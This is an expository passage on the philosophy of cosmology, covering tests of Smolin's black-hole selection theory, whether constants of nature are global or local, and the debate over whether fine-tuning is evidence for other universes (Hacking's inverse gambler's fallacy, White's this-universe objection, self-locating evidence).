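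Astronomers have since found heavier neutron stars. The pulsar J0740+6620 has about 2.08 solar masses, with an uncertainty of 0.07, and J0952−0607 has about 2.35, with an uncertainty of 0.17. Smolin's 2004 limit is therefore wrong. His revised limit of two solar masses is still just compatible with J0740+6620 but fits J0952−0607 poorly. No well-measured neutron star has reached 2.5 solar masses, the mass at which refutation would be certain, but the limit he predicted was lower.

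Bramante and Raj (2024), in *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, reject this kind of test. They argue from evolutionary biology that a small change can appear to improve reproduction without improving it overall. In their version of the theory, dark matter slowly converts dead stars into black holes over about 100 trillion years. More than 75 per cent of the ordinary matter in galaxies would end up in black holes, compared with about 1 per cent in Smolin's version. This conversion requires dark matter particles with a certain range of masses and interactions, which underground detectors could look for. Their version can still be tested, but it saves the theory by replacing the prediction on which Smolin staked it.

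### An ensemble that follows from other physics

*La polémica del multiverso* (Gangui, 2020) quotes a more general reply to the demand for falsifiability, from the physicist Don Page. He argues that we cannot test a theory's claims about things nobody can observe, but we can test a theory that uses such things to explain and predict what we do observe. On this view, the ensemble need not be testable by itself. It can gain support from a theory that has passed tests in our own universe, which is the kind of support Earman and McMullin required.

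Gangui accepts this reply only for regions that share an origin and a space-time with ours. He says such regions could be ruled out, for example, if space closed up on itself and light had already had time to travel all the way round, because we could then see the whole of space and there would be no separate regions beyond. Gangui thinks no observation could confirm or refute universes with no connection to ours. Carter's ensemble of all conceivable combinations would presumably include many of these.

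Inflation is the leading candidate for a theory that implies other regions. In the versions that Linde and Alexander Vilenkin developed, it ends in some places but continues in others, producing new regions forever. Observations support inflation in general, since space is very nearly flat and the early irregularities have the pattern that simple models predict. But Smolin objected in 2004 that these observations could not distinguish models in which inflation continues forever from those in which it stops everywhere.

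In March 2025 the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile released new measurements of the background radiation that, combined with other data, mildly disfavored some popular models of inflation. Such measurements can rule out particular models, but they directly test only the late stage of inflation whose effects we can see in the sky. Whether inflation continues elsewhere depends on how a model behaves outside that stage.

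Carter's proposal needs constants that differ between regions, and Ellis points out that even endless inflation does not by itself produce them. The underlying physics must also allow many stable states, and different regions must settle into different ones. The string landscape may provide the states, but Ellis thinks that even inflation and string theory together do not imply varying constants without extra assumptions.

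The landscape also has much weaker support than inflation. No experiment has confirmed string theory, and theorists still disagree about whether it allows long-lived states with positive vacuum energy, which our universe seems to need. In 2024 string theorists constructed explicit candidates, but they used an approximation whose corrections nobody has fully calculated. In March 2025 the DESI galaxy survey reported signs that dark energy, the cause of the accelerating expansion, is weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. If the result holds up, our universe is not in a state with constant vacuum energy, the kind theorists usually count in the landscape.

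Smolin also objects to combining the two theories. Inflation produces new regions at energies at least a trillion times higher than those of ordinary particle physics, where small differences in the masses of light particles hardly matter. He therefore expects inflation to scatter these masses at random, so it could not predict their values. But selection by observers requires only that the masses vary widely, so random scatter would suit Carter's explanation well if the landscape exists.

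## Whether constants of nature are global or local

If inflation sets particle masses at random, electrons may be heavier in one part of space than in another. Carter's definition of the ensemble, in which initial conditions and fundamental constants can vary between universes, did not provide for this. In 1974 he explained that initial conditions refer essentially to local features and constants to global ones, but added that the distinction "is not clear cut". In the 1970 typescript, which Bettini quotes, he had called it "not at all clear cut".

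A local feature, such as temperature, can vary from place to place or over time within one universe, while a global feature, such as the charge of the electron, is the same everywhere and always. Our universe contains a wide range of temperatures, so selection can explain why observers find a mild one without appealing to other universes. But as far as anyone knows, the electron's charge has only one value in our universe. Selection could explain that value only if other values occur elsewhere, which is why Carter introduced the ensemble.

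Carter's main example shows how unclear the line between global and local constants is. Physicists usually count the curvature of space among the initial conditions, which would make it local. Carter called the curvature, κ, a basic cosmological constant and applied the strong principle to it. He could do so because he used the simplest big bang model, in which matter has the same density everywhere and a single number gives the curvature of all space. In a less uniform universe, the curvature would vary from place to place and so would be local.

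*Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) gives a general reason why cosmologists find this line hard to draw. In a laboratory, physicists can repeat an experiment or interfere with it. They attribute what changes to circumstances and what stays the same to laws. Cosmologists have only one universe, and they can neither rerun it nor interfere with it.

In 1970 Carter argued against hoping to derive every global constant from a deeper theory, because there is no sharp line between global and local constants. His brief remark makes sense if some apparent constants are really accidents of our region. No law would imply their values, and physicists would not know which constants to try to derive until they knew which were local. Carter left this argument out of the 1974 paper.

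### Icke's question

After the Cracow talk, Icke asked why anything in nature has to be constant. Carter replied that he preferred the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations, which is that the constants do not vary in space or time. He did not argue that they must be constant, and he agreed that if the strength of gravity can differ between universes, one can also imagine it varying within ours.

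Observations gave strong evidence against even very small changes in the fine-structure constant or in the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's. The evidence was weaker for gravity, and Carter could not absolutely rule out a theory by Carl Brans and Dicke in which the strength of gravity depends on a field that can vary. Carter therefore treated constancy as something physicists had observed, and they can observe only part of the universe.

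The rest of his answer was the superselection rule. A short calculation shows how it would keep the constants fixed within each universe. Let g be the operator for the strength of gravity, and let universes 1 and 2 have the different values g₁ and g₂. For any physical quantity A, the rule says that gA = Ag. Applying both sides to the pair of universes gives

(g₁ − g₂) ⟨1|A|2⟩ = 0.

The term ⟨1|A|2⟩ measures how strongly A connects universe 1 and universe 2. Since g₁ and g₂ differ, it must be zero for every A, including the energy, which governs how a state changes over time. So no process can turn universe 1 into universe 2, and no measurement can reveal that the state vector contains both.

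The rule expresses the constancy of the constants in quantum terms but does not explain it. Carter said only that constancy would presumably follow from such a rule, if the constants really are constant. His comparison with electric charge shows the rule's limits. The total charge of the universe never changes, but charge is spread unevenly through space and moves about. The rule can keep the strength of gravity fixed if it is a single number like the total charge, but does not apply if it has a separate value at each place, as the density of charge does. Carter therefore had to assume that the constants are global to use the rule.

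### Kepler and the planets

Physicists have been wrong before about which numbers are fundamental. In his book *Mysterium Cosmographicum*, written in the 1590s, the astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to explain why there were exactly six planets, the number then known, and what determined the spacing of their orbits (*Fine-Tuning, Complexity, and Life in the Multiverse*, 2018).

Kepler answered both questions with the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. Nesting the solids with a sphere inside and outside each one takes exactly six spheres, one for each planet. Each solid also fixes the ratio between the radii of the spheres around and inside it. The tetrahedron, which Kepler placed between Jupiter and Mars, gives a ratio of 3, and Jupiter is on average 3.4 times as far from the Sun as Mars. The cube gives 1.73 for Saturn and Jupiter, where the true figure is 1.83. The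 dodecahedron is less accurate, giving 1.26 for Mars and the Earth, where the true figure is 1.52. *Conference Summary and Outlook* (2018), a survey of particle physics, says the theory was reasonably successful by the standards of the time, but that the agreement was a fluke.

We now know that the number and sizes of planetary orbits depend on the cloud of matter from which the planets formed, and that planets of other stars have different orbits. Donoghue (2016), in *The Multiverse and Particle Physics*, concludes that it would be useless to look for a law that gives the Earth's distance from the Sun. Physicists can instead look for a theory of how planets form, which would predict how often each distance occurs. Our solar system has too few planets to test such a theory well, but astronomers can test it on other planetary systems. Selection then explains why we live on a planet at a distance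 suitable for life.

Donoghue suggests that some of the 26 parameters of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, may be set by local circumstances, like the Earth's distance from the Sun. He still thinks the search for a theory that fixes them is worthwhile. The comparison is weakest on the evidence, because astronomers can see other planetary systems but nobody has seen a region where electrons have a different mass.

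Kepler's later work is also a warning against giving up too soon. He found that, for every planet, the square of its year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. He would have been wrong to conclude from the failure of the solids that orbits follow no mathematical rule.

A fundamental theory might fix some constants and leave others to chance. *Fine-Tuning, Complexity, and Life in the Multiverse* illustrates this with an analogy from the physicist Paul Davies. Every snowflake has the same sixfold symmetry because of the structure of the water molecule, but each has its own pattern.

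Some of the constants left to chance may have nothing to do with life. Donoghue's example is the top quark, the heaviest known particle. A modest change in its mass would leave atoms and nuclei essentially as they are, so selection cannot explain the value it has. If the mass is local, it needs no more explanation than Neptune's distance from the Sun. This would help with Carter's criterion for taking the ensemble seriously, which required strict limits on every constant and so was hard to meet for the muon. A theory of local constants predicts strict limits only for the constants that matter to observers, and chance values for the rest.

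### Ellis's chaotic universe

In the infinite universe that Ellis described in 1979, initial conditions are local. Some regions are smooth and others very uneven, and curvature also varies by region. Observers live only where galaxies can form, so they see a smooth region with little curvature. Explaining this does not require a second universe.

The model needs infinitely many regions. If a region has any chance above zero of being nearly flat, infinitely many of them will be. Earman points out that this reasoning fails for a feature whose measure is exactly zero. Suppose the curvature of a region can take any value in a continuous range, with no value favoured. The chance that it is exactly zero is then zero, and we should not expect to find a perfectly flat region even among infinitely many. Ellis's model could therefore explain why space is nearly flat, but not why it is perfectly flat,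 if it is.

It cannot explain the constants either. Newton's gravitational constant is a single number in Einstein's equations, and a physicist who wants it to vary has to replace it with a field, as Brans and Dicke did.

### Linde's domains

Linde (2015), in *A brief history of the multiverse*, recalls that physicists used to avoid anthropic arguments for a similar reason. If a parameter is a constant in the basic equations, nothing can change it. He adds that applying quantum theory to the whole universe does not by itself let the constants vary. This counts against Carter's hope that the ensemble goes little further than Everett's branches.

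But many quantities that physicists call constants do not appear in the basic equations as fixed numbers. The electron's mass, for example, depends on the value of the Higgs field, which fills all space. Linde (2003), in *Inflation, Quantum Cosmology and the Anthropic Principle*, explains how this can make constants local:

1. A field tends to settle where its energy is lowest, like a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley.
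2. The simplest theories have only one valley, but others have several.
3. The field can settle in different valleys in different places.
4. Particles then have different masses, and forces different strengths, although the basic equations are the same everywhere.
5. Inflation enlarges each place until its inhabitants can see nothing beyond it.

Linde first proposed this in a preprint he wrote during a 1982 symposium in Cambridge. His example in the proceedings was a theory that unifies the three forces other than gravity. As the universe cools, the field in this theory can settle, with comparable probability, into a state that leads to the forces we know or into one with different forces. Experiments have since ruled out the simplest theory of this kind, but the mechanism works in any theory whose fields can settle into more than one state.

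The field can end up in different valleys even if it starts in the same one everywhere. Inflation stretches and freezes small quantum fluctuations, which makes the field's value vary from place to place. In one theory that Linde considers, the valleys are about a thousandth of a Planck mass apart, while early fluctuations can be as large as a tenth of a Planck mass, so the field can easily jump from one valley to another.

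In a typical model, an initial patch as small as 10⁻³³ centimetres grows to about 10 to the power of 10¹² centimetres across, while the part of the universe we can see is only about 10²⁸ centimetres across. Physicists inside such a domain would find the same constants wherever they looked, and would naturally take them to be global. Linde's theory therefore predicts the evidence that Carter cited to Icke.

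The size of the domains also explains why conditions suitable for life extend across the whole sky, even though suitable conditions near the solar system would have been enough for us. Linde raises this problem for universes made to suit life, and Boltzmann's chance regions had it too. In Linde's theory, everything we can see grew from one tiny patch, so the constants would be uniform throughout whether or not life needed them to be.

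Linde and others later applied the idea to two quantities that Carter's paper had treated as global. In some theories, a field that fluctuates during inflation determines the ratio of matter to radiation, so Carter's η differs between domains. If the theory of Brans and Dicke is right, the strength of gravity also differs between domains.

### A broader weak principle

If the electron's mass varies between regions of one larger world, then asking why we measure this mass amounts to asking why we live in this region. Questions about our location fall under the weak anthropic principle. Earman concludes that a somewhat broadened weak principle, which applies to regions of space and time in a "superworld", then replaces the strong principle.

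Linde saw this in 1982, when he wrote that his domains might provide a basis for "some kind of Weak Anthropic Principle". The 2024 review *Fundamental constants* likewise treats such a multiverse as a limit on the Copernican idea that our position in space is not special. The weak version of the rule that Carter gave in 2004 leads to the same result, because Linde's larger world is a single model of the universe.

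Carter thought a short-lived closed universe unlikely because it would restrict a parameter of the universe and not just our date within it. But in a world like Ellis's, some regions collapse early and others do not, so living in a short-lived one would also be a matter of location. To judge whether that was unlikely, we would need to know how many observers live in each kind of region.

Carter called Dicke's use of the weak principle a complete physical explanation. Explaining the electron's mass by our location would take the same form, but it would require information that Dicke did not need. The big bang theory implies that the universe has passed through every age up to the present once, but physicists have to work out which electron masses occur in Linde's domains and how often.

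Donoghue emphasises that nobody knows this measure. A particle's mass depends on a number that describes how strongly it interacts with the Higgs field. This number is about three millionths for the electron and about one for the top quark. Suppose it can lie anywhere between one millionth and one. If all values are equally likely, the chance of a number as small as the electron's is about two in a million. If every factor of ten is equally likely instead, the chance is about 8 per cent. Donoghue expects different theories to imply different measures, so answering the question requires a specific theory.

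The theory must also have enough valleys for at least one to resemble our world. Donoghue estimates that this takes at least 10⁶⁰ valleys, and perhaps more than 10¹²⁰, if the energy of empty space also varies and the parameters are spread fairly evenly. A theory with two or three valleys, like those Linde first considered, would have too few. Even if a theory had enough, physicists could ask why the basic laws have so many valleys and why inflation fills them.

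In principle, this does not make the explanation worse than Dicke's. Dicke explained the observed age of the universe by the lifetimes of stars, which depend on the strength of gravity and the masses of particles, but he did not explain those quantities. His explanation was complete only in that, given the laws and constants, nothing about the age remained puzzling. If physicists knew the laws of the larger world and its measure, they could explain the electron's mass equally well.

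The laws of the larger world would be the same in every domain, so selection among domains could not explain them. Explaining them by selection would require many larger worlds with different laws, which is Carter's original ensemble on a larger scale. Otherwise, one would have to derive the laws or accept them without explanation. Linde concludes that even a final theory of everything would not uniquely determine the properties of the particles around us, which is close to what Carter wrote in 1970.

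## Whether our universe's fitness for life is evidence for other universes

Linde's domains, like Carter's universes, must exist to explain what observers see. Earman and McMullin wanted physics to supply the evidence that they do. Leslie and many others think we already have evidence in fine-tuning, the claim that life is possible only if a parameter falls within a small part of the range it might have had. If there is one universe and its constants were set at random, it was very unlikely to contain life. If there are many universes with different constants, life somewhere is much less surprising. Critics reply that the same inference would be an obvious mistake in a casino.

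### Hacking's dice

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking named the mistake in *The inverse gambler's fallacy* (1987). He describes a gambler who walks into a room just before somebody rolls a pair of dice. An onlooker invites him to bet on how many rolls there have been that evening, and he asks to see the next roll first. It is a double six, so the gambler decides that there have probably been quite a few rolls.

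The chance of rolling a double six is 1 in 36, and the chance of at least one in a hundred rolls is 94 per cent. A gambler who hears only that somebody rolled a double six that evening therefore has some reason to suspect a long session. But Hacking's gambler sees a double six on a particular roll, and the chance of that was 1 in 36 whether it was the first roll or the hundredth, so it is no evidence of a long session. The ordinary gambler's fallacy is to expect a double six because there has not been one for a long time. Hacking's gambler makes the same mistake in the other direction when he infers a long session from a double six.

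Hacking had in mind Wheeler's cyclic universe, whose constants change from one cycle to the next. Suppose we argue that our cycle's fitness for life would be an incredible fluke if ours were the only cycle, so there must have been many before it. Earlier cycles have no effect on the constants in this one, so Hacking thought we would be reasoning like the gambler.

He did not bring this charge against Carter's ensemble, which he took to contain every possible big bang universe at once. In a passage that *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* quotes, he says that in Carter's case "nothing is left to chance". Our universe is possible and all possible universes exist, so ours exists. Observers can see only universes that support them, so we see an orderly one. Both steps are deductions. Wheeler's series, by contrast, contains a universe like ours only if the right constants happen to come up.

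Few philosophers have accepted this distinction. Van Brakel (1988) argued in *Is Our Universe a Mere Fluke?* that it cannot depend on whether the universes exist together or in turn. He imagines a deity who makes universes by drawing from an urn. Whether she draws one item at a time or uses many hands to draw from many identical urns, the statistics are the same. Hacking could answer that Carter's ensemble is complete, while a random series might omit some kinds of universe. Bostrom objects that even this difference can become negligible. If Wheeler's series never ends and every cycle has the same nonzero chance of producing a universe like ours, the probability that one appears is 1. It would be odd if the argument worked for Carter's ensemble but failed completely for this series.

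### Sleepers who wake on a double six

In 1988 Leslie, P. J. McGrath and Whitaker independently replied to Hacking that his story leaves out the selection effect. The gambler would have seen the roll whatever it was, but we could not have seen a universe unfit for life, just as the man in front of Leslie's firing squad could not have seen himself dead. If the gambler instead had to wait outside until somebody rolled a double six, he would have good reason to think, when the door opened, that there had been many rolls.

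In McGrath's version, Jane goes to sleep while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once. The players will wake her only if at least one of them rolls a double six. When she wakes, she is right to infer that there were several players, because her chance of waking would be 1 in 36 with one player and 94 per cent with a hundred.

The American philosopher Roger White replied in 2000 with a different arrangement. An unknown number of sleepers each have a partner with a pair of dice, and each sleeper will wake only if her own partner rolls a double six. Jane knows all this, and she wakes. Her chance of waking was 1 in 36 whether she was the only sleeper or one of a million, so she has learned nothing about how many others there are.

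Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, explains the contrast by means of two selection effects that White distinguished:

- **The mere selection effect:** if we exist, some universe is fit for life.
- **The converse selection effect:** if some universe is fit for life, we exist.

Both have counterparts in McGrath's story, because anybody's double six would wake Jane. In White's story a double six might wake somebody else, and White thinks our situation is like this. If a different universe had received the right constants, other creatures would have lived in it. He says we would have been bound to exist somewhere only if we had been something like disembodied spirits waiting for a suitable universe.

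Jane differs from us in one respect, since she exists before anyone rolls the dice. To remove this difference, Goff imagines a Jane who owes her life to fertility treatment. She discovers that her doctor, during a breakdown, rolled dice once and fertilised the egg only because they showed a double six. Should she conclude that many other doctors have done the same with other eggs? Goff says not, because what they did had no bearing on the roll that decided her own conception. (If the doctor might have kept rolling for the same egg, Jane could reasonably infer many rolls. But that would correspond to a single universe with many attempts at its constants, which is not what defenders of the ensemble propose.)

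Leslie's story of the scientist who fished once for each frozen egg is almost the same case, but Leslie thought the surviving boy should believe there were millions of eggs rather than one. On White's reasoning, the boy's own survival was equally unlikely either way. The boy might still suspect that the scientist had lied about the fishing, but that would not support any particular number of eggs. Since two such similar stories lead to opposite verdicts, another story is unlikely to settle the question.

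### Some universe or this universe

White traced the disagreement to two ways of stating the evidence. To see how much the choice between them matters, suppose that a big bang can produce any of 1,000 equally likely settings of the constants, and that only one permits life. We can then compare the hypothesis that there is a single universe with the hypothesis that there are 1,000, each with an independent setting.

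If the evidence is that *some* universe permits life, its probability is 0.1 per cent with a single universe. With 1,000 universes it is

1 − (999/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63.2 per cent.

The evidence therefore favours the ensemble by about 632 to 1. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the ensemble is now 99.8 per cent probable.

If the evidence is that *this* universe permits life, the probability of that evidence is 0.1 per cent on both hypotheses, because the settings of the other 999 universes make no difference to ours. The evidence therefore leaves the probability of the ensemble at 50 per cent.

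We know both facts, and White argues that we have to use the more specific one, a rule he calls the total evidence requirement. Suppose White feels sick, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. Adam's drinking would make it more likely that somebody in the room feels sick. But White knows that he himself is the sick person, and Adam's drinking doesn't explain that. Hacking had made the same point with a good swimmer, John, who drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane hits the Gulf of Mexico. It follows that John drowned in Lake Ontario or the Gulf. A hurricane would explain that very well, but it would be absurd to blame the hurricane for his death.

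White's argument, which philosophers now call the this-universe objection, has the following steps:

1. We should use the most specific evidence we have, which is that this universe permits life.
2. This universe might have had other constants, and it had only a small chance of permitting life.
3. Other universes do not affect that chance.
4. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable.
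5. Therefore our universe's fitness for life does not support the existence of other universes.

In a 2003 reply to White, Neil Manson and Michael Thrush offered counterexamples to the total evidence requirement. Goff does not think they succeed, and an example in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) suggests how much would go wrong without the requirement. In the example, someone is reading a 410-page history of the Napoleonic wars. It is extremely unlikely that a single universe would contain a book with exactly those words in that order, and nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times likelier that one of 10¹⁰⁰ universes would. If we used only the fact that somebody, somewhere, reads this book, an ensemble of that size would become virtually certain, even if we had first given it a chance of one in a million. Almost any detailed experience, even eating a sandwich,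 would have the same effect. Isaacs and colleagues therefore agree with White that we may not ignore the fact that the universe in question is ours, but they deny that he has shown what follows from it.

Bostrom objects that White has no reason to treat our universe as special. In the numerical example, learning that some universe permits life raises the probability of the ensemble to 99.8 per cent, and learning that this universe is ours lowers it back to 50. Learning that it was some other universe would not have counted against the ensemble in the same way. But White does have a reason for the difference, because he takes it for granted that our universe exists, so the existence of any other would show that there is more than one.

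Bostrom also denies that universes are like unrelated rolls of the dice. In most ensembles that physicists have proposed, the universes have something in common, such as the inflating space that produces them. Information about one universe may then be information about the shared mechanism, and so about the other universes. Smolin's theory is an extreme case, since his universes inherit their constants. Kenneth Boyce, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, concedes this point about Smolin but answers in *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection* that White was attacking a narrower claim, that fine-tuning supports an ensemble through chance variation and selection alone.

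### Whether we might have lived in another universe

White's critics can also deny that our existence depended on this particular universe. Manson and Thrush suggest that the material from which we arose might have formed elsewhere. People who believe in souls separate from bodies may also find White's waiting spirits less strange. If we could have existed in any habitable universe, McGrath's sleeper resembles us more closely than White's does.

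The philosopher Darren Bradley defended the inference in 2009 with the example of an urn that holds either one ball or two, depending on the toss of a coin. Each ball is equally likely to be large or small. The urn has a hole that lets out a small ball, if there is one, but is too narrow for a large one. The probability that a small ball comes out is 1/2 if the urn holds one ball and 3/4 if it holds two, so its appearance favours two balls by three to two. The narrow hole represents the fact that we can observe only universes that permit life.

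Klaas Landsman objected in 2016 that each universe should be a separate urn with a single ball in it. An observer watches only one urn, and a small ball comes out of it with probability 1/2 however many other urns there are. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, points out that both calculations are correct. Bradley's urn is the right model if it is rational to reason as though we might have lived in another universe, and Landsman's is right if it is not, so the urns do not settle the disagreement.

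Friederich offers the Earth as a case nearer to cosmology. Life could not have evolved here if the Earth's mass, chemistry or distance from the Sun had been very different. People do not find this deeply mysterious, because there are vast numbers of planets and we had to be on a habitable one. An objector could say that other planets do not make *this* planet any more likely to be habitable. Manson and Thrush dismiss that objection as "no good", and imply that the parallel objection about universes is no better.

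Friederich is less sure. He thinks we find the reasoning about planets natural because we know from other evidence that there are many. If the sky were always overcast, someone could consistently maintain that the Earth was lucky, and that inferring other planets from our luck would be the inverse gambler's fallacy. He suggests that accepted standards of rationality may not determine who is right about universes. Independent evidence for other universes would make the dispute unnecessary, as it has for planets, but he doubts that physicists will obtain it.

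### Evidence about our own place in the world

Isaacs and colleagues think we can make progress by replacing the stories with explicit rules. They begin with a weakness in White's use of the name α for our universe. Boyce discusses a simple example of it in *Fine-Tuning Indexical Evidence*. Separate coin tosses decide whether the lights go on in Room 1 and Room 2. Let "Alpha" name Room 1 if Room 1 is lit, and Room 2 otherwise. Whichever room Alpha is, it had a 50 per cent chance of being lit. But Alpha is dark only if both rooms are dark, so we should be 75 per cent confident that Alpha is lit.

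We likewise gave the name α to a universe we were already living in. Even if that universe had a one in a thousand chance of permitting life, it does not follow that we should have assigned a probability of one in a thousand to the statement "α permits life". In a 2003 postscript, White regretted relying on the name and restated his argument in the first person. In this version, our universe's fitness for life is evidence for other universes only if their existence makes it more likely that *I* would observe a universe fit for life.

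Philosophers call this kind of information self-locating evidence, because it concerns our own place in the world. *Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes superficial from pure self-locating uncertainty. If I wake up and wonder what time it is, my uncertainty is superficial, because each answer corresponds to a different way the world might be, and in each I wake at only one time. If I knew every fact about an ensemble except which of its universes was mine, my uncertainty would be purely about my location. Isaacs and colleagues remark that it is hard to see how physics could tell us what probabilities to use in the second case.

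They compare three rules for doing so:

- **Self-sampling** treats you as a random member of all the observers in whatever world is actual. It considers what proportion of them have evidence like yours, and rules out worlds with no observers.
- **Self-indication** multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in it who have your evidence. A hypothesis gains support in proportion to the expected number of such observers.
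- **Compartmentalized conditionalization** asks only whether a world contains at least one observer with your evidence.

We can apply these rules to the example of the thousand settings by supposing that each habitable universe contains one observer. The result of compartmentalized conditionalization also depends on how unusual our evidence is, so we assume that any given observer has a one in four chance of sharing it. The table shows how strongly each approach favours 1,000 universes over one.

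| Approach | One setting in 1,000 permits life | Every setting permits life |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Self-sampling | 632 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 885 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

All three rules favour the ensemble when life is rare, contrary to White, but they differ in how much of that support depends on fine-tuning. Under self-sampling, the support comes entirely from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes no difference under self-indication, because the expected number of observers is 1,000 times greater with the ensemble than with a single universe whether life needs one particular setting (1 against 0.001) or any setting will do (1,000 against 1). White had anticipated this approach and correctly objected that it makes fine-tuning irrelevant. He was wrong to think that stricter fine-tuning would weaken the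 case for the ensemble, because it reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor on both hypotheses.

Each of these rules has an implausible consequence. Self-indication supports any hypothesis with a huge population, whatever else we observe. Under compartmentalized conditionalization, the Napoleonic history would prove that an ensemble exists. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that a device will destroy humanity in the year 2200, and that otherwise we will spread across the universe for a billion years. If we survive, people with our evidence will be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives. Self-sampling therefore counts our early position as overwhelming evidence that the device will go off.

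Because of these problems, Isaacs and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on choosing a rule. They assume that universes are independent of one another and have the same chances, that people's evidence depends only on what their own universe is like, and that a difference between two possible worlds matters only if it appears in somebody's evidence. They also assume that we know somebody exists. The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two universes:

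1. With one universe, the probability that exactly one is inhabited is 0.1 per cent.
2. With two universes it is about 0.2 per cent, since either of them could be the inhabited one.
3. If exactly one universe is inhabited, the people in it have the same evidence whether or not there is an empty one as well. Their evidence cannot cancel the advantage of the second hypothesis.
4. With a single universe, our existence already tells us that exactly one is inhabited. With two, both might be, which can only add to the probability of that hypothesis.

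The evidence therefore favours two universes over one by at least 1.998 to 1. By the same steps, it favours 1,000 universes over one by at least 368 to 1. Anyone who denies that finding ourselves in a habitable universe supports the ensemble has to reject one of the assumptions. White can hardly reject the independence of universes, because his own argument relies on it.

Boyce defends White by arguing that we should take the existence of this universe as given, and then ask whether its fitness for life adds any evidence for others. In his model, two coins decide independently whether each of two rooms exists, and each room that exists has a sleeper who wakes only on a double six. Before any evidence, the probability that both rooms exist is 1/4. A sleeper who learns "this room exists" should raise it to 1/2, since only the other coin is still in doubt. Waking up on a double six leaves it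 at 1/2, so the dice add no evidence for a second room, as White said.

But the sleeper ends up twice as confident that there are two rooms as she was at the start. If the model fits our case, this universe's existence supports the existence of others, and a physicist deciding what to believe should count that support wherever it comes from. Boyce accepts that there may be a good argument of this kind, but denies that it is an argument from fine-tuning.

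Even that is not quite true on every rule. Boyce calculates that if the sleeper also takes account of her own place among the possible observers, self-sampling lowers her final probability slightly, to 0.497. If the sleepers were certain to wake, it would be only 0.333. Someone who already knew she was awake, and then learned that waking had required a double six, should therefore become more confident that there are two rooms. Physicists learned about fine-tuning in this order, since they knew that life existed long before they calculated how easily it might not have. According to Ruyant's *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse* (2024), Friederich later defended the inference in this way, treating life as background knowledge and the narrowness of the required range as the new evidence.

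Boyce returned to the subject in a talk at a physics conference in December 2025. In *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*, Boyce (2025) discussed analogies like the gambler outside the room, in which a selection effect does make an improbable outcome evidence of many trials.

### Whether our universe could have had other constants

White assumed that our universe could have had different constants and still been the same universe. Rodney Holder rejected this in 2002. If a universe's constants are essential to it, as having three sides is to a triangle, then our universe exists whenever its combination of constants occurs somewhere. In the numerical example, the probability of that is 0.1 per cent with one universe and 63 per cent with a thousand, so the evidence again favours a thousand universes by 632 to 1. Hacking's exemption for Carter's ensemble also requires a universe's constants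 to be essential to it. An ensemble with every combination of constants is certain to include a universe like ours, but if ours could have had a different combination, it was still luck that it got this one.

Holder argued that White had contradicted himself by using α as a fixed name for our universe while allowing that our universe might not have permitted life. Goff replied that the feature we use to identify something need not be essential to it. We recognise water as the colourless liquid that falls from the sky, but it would still be water if it never rained. Manson and Thrush, more cautious than Holder, said only that Hacking and White had not shown that our universe could have had other constants.

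Juhl (2005), in *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'*, accepts that Hacking identified a real fallacy but denies that arguments for many universes commit it. Juhl holds that more universes make it more probable that ours would be among them, whether or not its constants are essential to it. He admits that the argument then doesn't depend on fine-tuning for life. Goff finds this suspicious, since a universe of any kind would be equally good evidence for a multitude of others. He also doubts that the probability rises at all. If infinitely many different universes could have existed in place of ours, then ours is infinitely unlikely to be among any finite number that do exist.

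Goff tries to supply the argument that Manson and Thrush found missing. He applies it to the ensemble that physicists most often propose, which combines eternal inflation with the string landscape. Each bubble of ordinary space gets its constants from the shape into which string theory's extra dimensions happen to curl up there. He argues as follows:

1. A bubble begins as a region of inflating space.
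2. Random processes then fix the constants in that region.
3. What makes a bubble the one it is, is the region it came from, much as a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm.
4. The region that became our bubble could have settled into other constants.
5. Therefore our universe could have had other constants, and the number of other bubbles did not affect which ones it received.

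Anyone who wants to keep Holder's reply for this ensemble has to deny the third step. They could say that a universe's origin and constants are both essential to it. Constants alone would not be enough, because two bubbles in different places could have the same constants and would then have to be the same bubble. If both are essential, the region and the universe are two different things, since the region could have existed without becoming this universe. Goff objects that this adds an entity only to avoid the fallacy, and that it is more natural to say that the region becomes the universe, as an embryo becomes an adult. His objection will not persuade philosophers who already believe that a statue and its clay are two things. Cosmologists cannot easily settle the matter either. Goff reports a 2020 survey in which those who took a position mostly agreed that our universe could have had other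 constants, but about as many complained that phrases like "this very universe" were obscure.

If Boyce is right, then once we take our universe's existence for granted, its essential constants would make it certain to permit life, with or without other universes. Its fitness for life would then be no evidence for an ensemble or a designer. Holder's reply can succeed only if we treat our universe's existence as part of the evidence rather than something we knew from the start.

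As Ellis noted, eternal inflation and string theory do not guarantee that the constants vary between bubbles, so every bubble might have the same ones. Some physicists take variation seriously partly because it would explain fine-tuning. Goff replies that the evidence concerns our bubble, and that if the uniform version makes our bubble more likely to permit life, the evidence supports the uniform version. In the numerical example, this happens only if the uniform version specifies constants that permit life. If it says only that all the bubbles share one of the thousand settings, our bubble has a one in a thousand chance of permitting life on both versions, and White's reasoning favours neither. Most of the rules that Isaacs and colleagues consider would favour variation when life is rare. The exception is self-indication, because the expected number of observers is the same on both versions,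 given the uniform version's small chance of making every bubble habitable.

### The chance of life in a single universe

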